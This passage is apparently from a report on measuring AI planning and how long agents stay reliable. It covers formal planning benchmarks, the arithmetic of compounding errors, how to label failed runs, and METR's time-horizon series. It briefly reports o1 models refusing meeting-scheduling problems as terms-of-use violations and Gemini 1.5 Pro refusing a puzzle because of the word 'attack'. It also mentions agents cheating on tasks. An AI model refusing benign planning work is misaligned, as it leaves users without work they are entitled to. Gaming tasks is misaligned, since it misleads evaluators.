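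Even with random names, a model might recognize Blocksworld and recall how to solve it. Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning for signs of this. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport and Floortile (robots painting a floor), but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner (an agent collecting spanners to tighten nuts). If recall explained its success, its score should have fallen far more in the domains it didn't recognize. With random names, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. This is good evidence against simple recall, though the model might have recognized a domain without naming it in its reasoning.

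The models also needed far more computing power. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved a problem within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 takes up more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned for much longer when the names were random, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens. The small drop in its score therefore understates how much the random names slowed it down.

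GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so OpenAI's models in this table went from solving 20 problems to solving 205 in four months. Most of that jump comes from comparing a model that answers directly with one that reasons first. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that first appeared in January 2025, solved 157. Testing only one company's models, or leaving out reasoning models, could make steady progress look like a sudden jump and lead forecasters to misjudge how much warning they had.

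### Whether the plans are efficient

A valid plan may still waste a lot of effort. At Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, compared Gemini 3 Pro's plans with the shortest possible ones. They built Blocksworld problems in which some blocks, the goal blocks, had to end up in a new tower. Each block lying on top of a goal block takes two actions to remove, and each goal block after the first takes two actions to stack:

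shortest plan = 2 × (blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1).

If one goal block lies under seven others and a second lies under three, the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

In one series of problems, every starting tower held a single goal block and the number of towers grew from 4 to 220. LAMA began to fail or produce longer plans than necessary at about 25 goal blocks, while Gemini 3 Pro produced shortest plans for some problems with over 100. A planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each. These problems are also unusually easy for a language model, because each tower can be handled separately with the same simple routine.

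Gemini 3 Pro solved about 58% of the problems in this series and found the shortest plan for only 21%, although the paper's summary describes near-perfect precision. Bohnet and colleagues then put two goal blocks in each tower, so that work on one interfered with the other, as in Sussman's puzzle. The success rate stayed about the same, but the share of shortest plans fell to 10%, and valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

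They also rewrote the problems as abstract graphs, without mentioning blocks or a table. The model still found shortest plans, but it began to fail at about 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150. In both versions, its reasoning grew by about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan, and the failures clustered where the reasoning was longest. This suggests that the model runs out of space for its reasoning or loses track of where it is in the plan more often than it picks the wrong subgoal. Scores on very long plans partly measure this bookkeeping, which is part of execution.

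### Planning in everyday language

Most goals that people give chatbots have no formal rules. In *TravelPlanner* (2024), a model has to plan a trip of three, five or seven days using a database of about four million entries, including flights, hotels and restaurants. A plan passes only if it meets every condition in the request and is consistent with common sense. In the first results, from February 2024, GPT-4 Turbo passed 0.6% of the time when it had to look up the information itself, and no other model passed.

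An easier version supplies all the information in advance. GPT-4 Turbo reached 4.4% on it, and in October 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues' study of o1 reported 10% for o1-preview. When they added a program that checked each itinerary and sent back the errors, for up to ten rounds, the figure rose to 65%, so the model could repair most of its failed plans with this feedback.

*NATURAL PLAN* (2024) also puts the information in the prompt, and covers trips, meetings and calendars. Each trip problem has a single correct answer, which makes grading easy. By October 2024, the smaller o1-mini solved 94% of the calendar problems, but o1-preview solved only 4% of the trips through ten cities. Both models refused to answer the meeting problems and flagged them as possible violations of the terms of use. A grader who counted these refusals as wrong answers would have mistaken them for planning failures.

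*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding of these tests. It has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. The model can make up to 400 tool calls to look up what it needs, and must then produce a schedule accurate to the minute or a shopping cart that makes the best use of coupons. It discovers some constraints only while searching, such as a museum being closed on the planned day. The benchmark checks results with fixed rules, after another model converts each itinerary into a standard format.

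In January 2026, GPT-5.2 had the best average, 44.6%, with 35.0% on travel and 54.2% on shopping. Its travel plans averaged 85.8 out of 100 on partial credit, but a single error, such as a closed museum or a missed connection, makes an itinerary fail. Turning off the model's reasoning, which is only one part of elicitation, cut its average to 4.5%, about a tenth of the original. *DeepPlanning* also tests an agent that acts and gathers information, so its scores measure the agentic capability being forecast at least as much as the chatbot planning used to forecast it.

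In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026), Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues had GPT-5 describe 50 formal problems in ordinary prose and checked the descriptions by hand. The tested model sees only the prose, and VAL checks its plan against the formal version. Ten of the problems are impossible. On the other 40, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning scored highest, at 77.5%, while the best agent scored 40%.

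The models recognized that a problem was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts. All four were older models without extended reasoning, so the scores are weak evidence about frontier models. Still, this design is the best of the group for an indicator, because it keeps the ordinary language of real requests and its scoring doesn't rely on a judge or a reference plan.

### Choosing problems for a tracker

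A planning benchmark can saturate quickly. The best score on PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld problems rose from 34% with GPT-4 to 62.6% and then to 97.8% by September 2024, though o1-preview still failed most problems that needed 20 steps or more. Corrêa and colleagues' problems are too hard to track progress in the early years, since GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved only 20. A tracker therefore needs both easy and hard problems from the start.

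It should also publish results by domain. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all solved every Spanner problem, so that domain no longer distinguishes them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 of 45 Sokoban problems. A total across domains may level off because models already solve every problem in some domains, even while they continue to improve in others.

The best protection is a generator that can make harder problems on demand. Debnath and colleagues found that a decades-old planning heuristic is a better guide to difficulty than the number of objects in a problem, which is the obvious thing to increase. The heuristic estimates the length of a plan as if no action ever undid anything. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan, compared with 0.66 for the number of objects, though only on problems with plans of up to 12 steps.

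Length isn't the whole of difficulty either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that a long plan may repeat a simple pattern, while a short Blocksworld plan can require careful thought about interfering subgoals. I would therefore vary

 the interference between subgoals separately from the length, and report the plan length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. Such a number has no ceiling, so it can go on rising for as long as the generator can make longer problems.

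Contamination is harder to spot than saturation because it looks like progress. The simplest check is to generate new problems with the same settings as the published ones. If a model does clearly better on the published set, its training data probably included the answers. New problems don't help if the model was trained on the domain itself. In that case, a tester needs new names or, better, a new domain. In an extreme case from *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a model trained to write plans scored 0% on disguised Blocksworld, where it tended to write the original Blocksworld actions instead of following the new rules.

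Smaller drops are ambiguous. o1-preview scored 52.8% with PlanBench's published disguise but 37.3% with new random strings. The published disguise may have leaked into its training data, but the testers also changed the prompt format, and random strings may be harder to work with. A practical advantage of random strings is that they avoid misleading words that can trigger refusals. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the version with words like "attack", saying that doing so would be harmful.

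Running a classical planner on the same problems makes these comparisons easier to interpret. Its ability doesn't change if its version, time limit and hardware stay the same, so if the planner Scorpion Maidu solves 65% of one year's problems and 50% of the next year's, the new set is harder, and a model whose score stays level has improved. Models need a fixed token budget and several attempts per problem. Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 Blocksworld problems with ordinary names and 39 with random ones, which gives an idea of how much a single attempt can vary.

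### What these tests leave out

Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) divide planning into discovering which actions are available and what they do, and choosing and ordering suitable actions to make a workable plan. Formal tests measure only the second part. To turn the dinner for eight into PDDL, someone would have to write an action called "borrow chairs", with its preconditions and effects, and include "everyone has a seat" in the goal. A model could then get full marks even if it would never have included chairs without being given that action. Its plan would also be a flat list of actions, which wouldn't show whether the model had divided the goal into sensible parts.

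Valmeekam and colleagues thought that language models were already good at discovering actions because of their broad knowledge, and that a wedding plan or a recipe seems impressive mostly because the ordering is trivial or the judge is forgiving. If so, the formal scores measure ordering, the skill that was holding models back, which is a reason to use them. But an agent pursuing an open-ended goal needs to discover actions as well as order them. A rise from 20 to 245 solved problems doesn't show whether models have become better at noticing what a vague goal requires.

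Some researchers have models write the formal problem themselves. Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025) surveyed about 80 papers and reports on this work in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*. They conclude that defining a whole domain is harder than describing a single problem within it, and that methods for single problems generally need a user to spell out each fact. The benchmark in *PDDLCoder* (2026) is closer to what people mean by breaking down a goal, but checking its answers is less certain. It covers 23 domains, and its descriptions deliberately leave out the kinds of fact to track, so the model has to choose them. Many different answers can then be right, and the study does not claim that a model's version is equivalent to the original.

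A tester could recover some of that certainty by removing one action from a domain file. The model would read a prose description of the situation and supply the missing action, and a classical planner would then solve the problem using the completed file. If the plan was also valid in the original domain, the model would have found a step it hadn't been given.

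## Telling planning failures from execution failures

The best language models now solve formal planning problems about as well as specialized planners, yet agents built on them still fail at long tasks. An agent may fail because its plan was bad or because it made a mistake carrying out a good one, and the result looks the same either way. The difference matters to forecasters because a decomposition score can only predict the failures that better planning would prevent. If most runs fail for other reasons, the score could rise for years while agents stay unreliable, or stay level while agents improve.

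### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent has a perfect plan and carries out each step correctly with probability *p*. If its errors are independent, it gets two steps in a row right with probability *p*², and *H* steps in a row with probability *p*^*H*. To find how many steps it completes with probability *s*, set *p*^*H* = *s* and take logarithms of both sides:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

| Step accuracy | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 80% probability |
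|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Sinha and colleagues use this formula to explain why progress on short tests can look slow while agents improve quickly. Raising step accuracy from 90% to 90.5% adds about a third of a step to the 50% length, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps. A single-step test would show the same half-point gain in both cases.

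The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents break all of these assumptions to some degree. According to the formula, the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be 3.1 times shorter than the length it completes half the time, whatever its step accuracy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that it was four to six times shorter. The paper measured length in human working time, so the comparison is loose, but one likely reason for the larger gap is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so an agent may fail some short tasks every time and finish some long ones easily.

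Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) found that errors still compound. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, they built tasks from linked segments, each depending on the results of the one before. When the pass rate per segment was 88%, 47% of runs passed all six segments. When it was 74%, only 16% did. Raising the per-segment rate to the sixth power predicts 46% and 16%.

The quality of the plan can go into the same calculation. If the agent's plan is sound with probability *q*, and an unsound plan always fails, the chance of completing a task of *n* steps is

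success = *q* × *p*^*n*.

On a 100-step task with *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.99, the agent succeeds 29% of the time. Better planning that raises *q* to 0.9 increases this to only 33%, while halving the error rate per step increases it to 48%. But if step accuracy is already 99.99%, the same improvement in planning raises success from 79% to 89%. Better planning therefore improves agents' results mainly once their execution is reliable. This supports the idea that planning scores could rise first, but forecasters also have to measure execution to know when better planning will start to matter.

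### Execution when the plan is supplied

In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of a set of common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The experiment gives the model both the plan (the sequence of words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), so nearly every mistake is an execution failure.

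The experiment used the open models Qwen3 and Gemma3 in sizes from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. All except the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. This is surprising because the task doesn't require the extra knowledge that larger models have.

When tested separately on looking up numbers and adding two numbers, the models were nearly perfect at both. They gradually got worse when they had to add each new number to a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up the number. Most of the difficulty was in keeping track of the current state, which developers also blamed for Auto-GPT's loops.

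Accuracy also fell as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Making the model bigger doesn't solve this. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

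Letting the model reason before each answer did solve the problem. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Deleting old turns from the history also helped, but this only works when the task requires only the latest total. Telling models to recheck their earlier answers was less successful. Gemma3 improved at first but then filled its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, while Qwen3 sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

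Reasoning also lets a model do more in one turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave all the words at once and asked for the sum, even the largest models that answered directly couldn't handle more than about six words. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate is constant and errors are independent, these results imply about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5, one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps, even though GPT-5 can handle 18 times as many words as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

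Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, and Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their task as necessary but not sufficient for real long tasks. They also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and found that agents repeated or built on their own mistakes in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulator). These figures are rough because whether a step was correct is often a matter of opinion.

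The models in that study date from 2025, but newer models still struggle with long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for working 3D scenes. In the coding harness Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 scored about one-fifth as much at 13 steps as on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score dropped much less in another harness, Codex CLI. We can't tell from these scores how much of the drop came from planning. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 77 command-line tasks. It attributes the difficulty partly to reasoning about the immediate problem and partly to preserving progress and turning partial solutions into finished ones.

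### What goes wrong in failed runs

Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organization that tests what AI agents can do, looked at the causes of failure more directly. They read 31 failed runs by an agent based on GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) and 32 by one based on o1, and gave each run one label.

| Type of failure | What it covers | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or tool choice | The plan couldn't work, or the chosen tools didn't suit it | 4 | 6 |
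| Incorrect mental math or reasoning | A wrong calculation or inference at a crucial step | 6 | 7 |
| Premature task abandonment | Giving a nonsensical answer, or an unchecked one, partway through | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | Trying the same thing again without making progress | 12 | 2 |
| Other | | 1 | 1 |

Planning accounts for only 13% of GPT-4's failures and 19% of o1's. That difference is too small to mean anything, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it had succeeded at more of the easy ones. The number of runs with repeated actions fell from 12 to two, which is too large a drop to be chance, but the two agents also had different scaffolds. o1's scaffold had the model write a plan, propose three commands that followed it and three that ignored it, and rate all six before running the best. This may have helped o1 avoid repeating itself.

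The table is also open to interpretation. An agent that submits its answer without checking it may have planned no checking step, which is a planning failure, or may have skipped a step that was in the plan. If every abandoned run were a planning failure, planning would account for 22 of o1's 32 failures instead of six. The labels show that GPT-4 often got stuck, but not how many of o1's failures were due to planning.

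Kwa and colleagues conclude that time horizons grew mainly because models became more reliable, adapted better to mistakes, and improved at reasoning and using tools. They don't list planning separately, although better reasoning presumably includes some of it.

### Recovery as a separate skill

Adapting to mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. Suppose an agent notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors before they do lasting harm. Its effective error rate per step is then

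(1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*).

An agent that gets 99% of steps right but can't repair its errors completes a 69-step task half the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes a 693-step task half the time. A test in which the model only writes a plan doesn't measure its ability to repair errors.

Recovery usually depends on some outside sign that something is wrong. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without outside information. That fits the poor results of rechecking in the running-sum experiment. A programming agent has an advantage because it can see from a failed test or an error message that its last change didn't work. Kwa and colleagues found that agents had much more trouble without such feedback, as when they had to work out a hidden function while using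 probes sparingly.

Agents also tend to look for information too late. In one METR task, the instructions mentioned a local file that explained how to use a programming interface. Even agents that succeeded usually started by guessing the commands, and opened the file only after getting an error. They recovered well, but they could have had the knowledge they needed from the start by reading the file first.

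### Whether agents follow the plans they write

A planning score is also less informative if the agent ignores its plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow their plans, using three open models on four benchmarks. Each model wrote a plan and then worked in a ReAct loop, reasoning briefly, taking an action and reading the result before choosing the next action. The plan stayed in the prompt, but nothing forced the model to follow it.

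On ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified (real bugs in open-source software) and Mind2Web (tasks on websites), the agents carried out the steps of their plans in order in 12–45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The range in the paper's summary is 22–45%, which omits the lowest result in its table. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5–21% of plans with six or seven. On a fourth benchmark, WebArena, which also uses websites, the overall figures were higher, at 42–68%.

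These percentages are uncertain because a program labeled whether each action matched a step in the plan. On a sample of 100 runs, its agreement with two human annotators was only fair (kappa scores of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators agreed with each other about as poorly (0.35). Leaving a plan also isn't always a mistake, since an agent may have learned something that made the plan obsolete.

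Oota and colleagues then built four executors, programs that each direct the agent using a particular type of plan. The predefined executor follows a complete plan without changing it. The sequential executor revises the rest of the plan after each step. The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals and hands each to a separate worker. The search executor tries several plans and has a judge choose the best result. The table gives the share of tasks DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed with each method.

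| Method | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct without a plan | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| ReAct with a plan in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Predefined | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Sequential | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Hierarchical | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Search | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Executor chosen by the model | 0.72 | 0.42 |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference. The best executor for each benchmark did better, nearly doubling that method's success rate on ALFWorld and adding eight percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. Oota and colleagues attribute the largest gains to execution. They are probably partly right, but the executors also produce different plans, so the comparison doesn't isolate execution. Search also gets several attempts at each task. When Oota and colleagues gave plain ReAct three attempts and the same judge, search still did better on ALFWorld, by 12 to 38 percentage points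 depending on the model. The hierarchical result of 0.84 doesn't depend on running several complete plans and choosing the best.

The researchers chose the executor by running every method on every task and picking the best one for each benchmark. When the models chose for themselves, they did no better than if their choices had been shuffled among the tasks. Choosing how to approach a task is arguably part of decomposition, and a test that grades only the resulting plan wouldn't measure that choice.

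The study also had a language model rate the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3. The ratings had almost no relation to success on the same tasks, with correlations no stronger than 0.18. DeepSeek's plans for the ReAct loop averaged 2.84 and led to success 48% of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. The ratings may have been too similar to be useful, since most averages were close to the maximum. This kind of rating would have been nearly useless for forecasting agent performance, though a harder test with stricter grading might do better.

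### Planning in advance or one step at a time

Comparing the predefined and sequential executors shows whether continually revising a plan helps. On ALFWorld, where the agent has to find out where objects are, revising helped all three models. On SWE-bench Verified, it slightly helped DeepSeek but lowered Qwen3.6's success from 0.30 to 0.24 and Gemma 4's from 0.25 to 0.17. The results on websites were also mixed. Revising lets the agent use what it has learned, but also gives a weaker model more chances to spoil an adequate plan.

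Stronger models may not need a separate planning step. *Embo-Harness* (2026), which uses frontier models to control robots, compared a model that planned as it went with a version where an extra call first divided the task into subtasks. The extra call took more time and didn't improve performance. The model may still have decomposed the task internally, so this result doesn't mean that decomposition was unimportant.

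Huang, Hua and colleagues distinguish a task's work from its depth to tell which tasks can be planned in advance. Work is the number of operations the task requires. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing the next command. Creating 500 folders takes a lot of work, but a short script can do it in a single turn. Repairing a server may take only a few commands, but fixing one fault may reveal another that nobody could have predicted.

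Researchers estimated a task's depth by finding the smallest turn limit at which an agent still succeeded. They told agents the limit and stopped them when they reached it. They applied this method to 734 tasks from six existing datasets. Of the computer-generated tasks that the agents could solve, 94% took three turns or fewer. In many of them, the agent wrote all its commands at the start and never read any output. The researchers then built 105 deeper tasks, and none of the six models they tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed half of them.

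How testers ask for a plan affects what a decomposition score can forecast. A chatbot that has to write its whole plan at once shows how well it can plan shallow tasks. For deeper tasks, testers could reveal information in stages. They might first ask for a plan to repair a server, then report that the first fix exposed a damaged file and ask for a new plan. The model would still only be writing text, so testers could measure replanning without building an agent.

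### A million steps with a supplied plan

When people supply a good enough decomposition, even a modest model can execute a very long task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made all of them correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

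Each call to the model dealt with one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned its move and the new position. MAKER threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong. It repeated each call until one answer led every other by three votes, then passed that answer to the next call.

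The voting is what makes a million steps possible. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the correct answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong and a move needs a lead of three votes to be chosen, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a billion, and the chance of completing the whole puzzle is 99.9%. Without voting, the chance of completing it is practically zero. The calculation assumes that repeated answers fail independently, which wasn't quite true. One step needed 18 rounds of voting, though the right move still won.

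Sinha and colleagues found that voting brought only marginal gains on the running-sum task. One likely reason for the difference from MAKER is that their model received its whole history each time, so its votes could share the same mistakes. Each call in MAKER received only the information needed for the next move.

Meyerson and colleagues state that people defined what counted as a step and put the strategy in the prompt, so the experiment tests execution and not what they call insight. The puzzle is unusually convenient for this purpose because each step has one right answer under the given strategy, the position of the disks contains everything that matters, and identical answers are easy to count. A research project or a business plan rarely has any of these properties. The strategy wasn't a large human contribution, since it is the one language models suggest most often when they aren't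 given one.

MAKER shows that a system can finish long tasks despite unreliable execution if someone can divide the work finely enough. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps in each subtask, so keeping subtasks small is crucial. If models learned to divide ordinary projects this way themselves, decomposition could become the main limit on what agents achieve. So far, Meyerson and colleagues report results with automatic decomposition only for multiplying large numbers, and these are promising but preliminary.

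### How to classify a failed run

A tracker can combine these findings by labeling the causes of failed runs consistently. The labels need to separate the source of the error (planning, execution or knowledge) from whether the agent could have recovered.

1. **Rule out other causes.** Check that the tools worked, the task was possible and the grader was right.
2. **Find the first error that mattered.** Go back to the earliest action or omission that put the run off course. Later errors may only be consequences of it.
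3. **Check for missing knowledge.** If the agent needed a fact or method that it didn't have, label the origin as knowledge. Note whether it could have looked it up.
4. **Check the plan.** If the agent had the necessary knowledge but its plan would have failed even with perfect execution, label the origin as planning.
5. **Check the step.** If the plan was sound and the agent had the knowledge, but it did the step wrongly or lost track of its progress, label the origin as execution.
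6. **Check for recovery.** If the agent then saw signs of the error and had the time and means to repair it, but didn't, add the label recovery.

If a chart has room for only one label per run, recovery should take precedence where it applies. Some errors are almost inevitable in a long run, and in these runs the agent would have succeeded if it had repaired the error.

The tester can check the labels by replaying the run. The tester restores the state just before the first error and restarts the agent several times each with no help, with a correct plan, and with the missing fact. The unaided runs are necessary because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. If only the correct plan makes the agent succeed much more often than with no help, planning was the problem. To test recovery, the tester restarts the agent just after the error and points the error out.

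In one of METR's runs, for example, an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had to debug a small amount of Python code. While editing a file, it put a backslash in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error. It tried many times to fix the error without understanding it, and eventually gave up.

Another agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made progress on the same task, so the task probably wasn't broken. The first error that mattered was a misplaced backslash. Nothing in METR's description suggests that the plan to edit the file was wrong, and GPT-4 Turbo knew enough Python to write the code, so the failure originated in execution. The syntax error clearly signaled a problem and the agent had many chances to respond, so the run also gets the label "recovery". A replay could test this by telling the agent that the backslash caused the error. If it still couldn't fix the file, the problem would look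 more like missing knowledge.

The Claude agent also made mistakes on this task. It put code in the wrong place, and its attempts to move the code caused indentation errors and duplicate functions. It then changed its approach and rewrote the whole file, which worked. A grader comparing the two agents' initial plans might have found no difference.

At least two people should label each run independently and publish how often they agree. Oota and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about whether an agent had followed its plan, and deciding why it failed is harder. If labelers can't agree on which runs failed because of planning, a change in the share of planning failures from one year to the next could reflect a change of labelers.

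## Tracking what agents can finish, from 2023 to 2026

Labeling failed runs can show why agents fail, but a forecaster also needs a dated record of what agents finish, because a decomposition score would have to predict that record. METR's time horizon is the best-known candidate for such a record because it expresses a model's results as a length of human work, so models from 2019 and 2026 can be compared on the same scale. The horizon has clearly grown fast, but its exact level at any date is much less certain.

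### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do each task with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if three people take one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. Writing a program that converts data to a new format by working out the rules from examples takes 56 minutes, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours. The team collected more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours, but still had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

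An agent then attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. METR's web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that staff choose a scaffold using a small separate set of tasks, limit the tokens and time for each run, and check suspicious runs for cheating. Each run counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a continuous score, such as the speed of a program, the agent must match a human level to succeed.

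Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results. Write *t* for the human length of a task, *h* for the agent's horizon and *β* for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

The probability is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon, where the probability is 0.8, is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*).

*tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread (tdo, 2025), quotes METR's first figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply that *β* is about 0.8. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 finishes 78% of half-hour tasks, 39% of four-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

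Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, the two horizons aren't independent measurements. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) pointed out that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model did better on very long tasks. Success on long tasks flattens the curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks even if the model does as well on them as before. A forecaster who cares about reliability should therefore also look at the raw success rates on short tasks.

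A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

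METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share the work. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. That is close to what Huang, Hua and colleagues call depth, so the horizon should reflect how well an agent replans as well as how well it plans at the start.

### The series so far

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The table gives later estimates on METR's original 170 tasks and on the 228 tasks it adopted in January 2026, with 95% confidence intervals for the newer set.

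| Model | Released | 50% horizon, 170 tasks | 50% horizon, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes | 5 minutes (3–10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes (170–729) |
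| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 hours (5.3–66 hours) |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by early March thought that prediction was much too conservative. Still, Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. METR had few very long tasks, and the lengths of many of them were estimates. Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks, so there were too few failures to determine where the curve crosses 50%.

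METR changed its tasks in January to help with this. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks that agents could cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those. METR also moved to Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but the move made little difference on the new tasks. Changing the tasks had a big effect on some models, raising GPT-5's estimate by 55% and lowering that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed.

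In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It responded in November with new, harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks that have checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

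These figures are inconsistent if read as one series. An increase from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is a little over one doubling in nine months. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 12-hour horizon would have grown to about 68 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was probably too uncertain to serve as a starting point, and an hour of the new tasks is probably harder for a model than an hour of the old ones. A tracker should calculate growth only among models that have attempted the same tasks.

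Anyone planning to replace a tracker's tasks needs to run several current models on both the old and new sets before those models become unavailable. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the 228 tasks, partly because some were no longer available. Trackers also have gaps, and a missing model may be more capable than any on the chart. METR's page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate.

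### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to models from 2019 to 2025 and found that horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. Most of the difference between seven months and 3.6 was already in METR's data, rather than coming from a sudden doubling in the pace of progress in 2026. METR's comparison in January shows that the doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts.

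| Models in the trend | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
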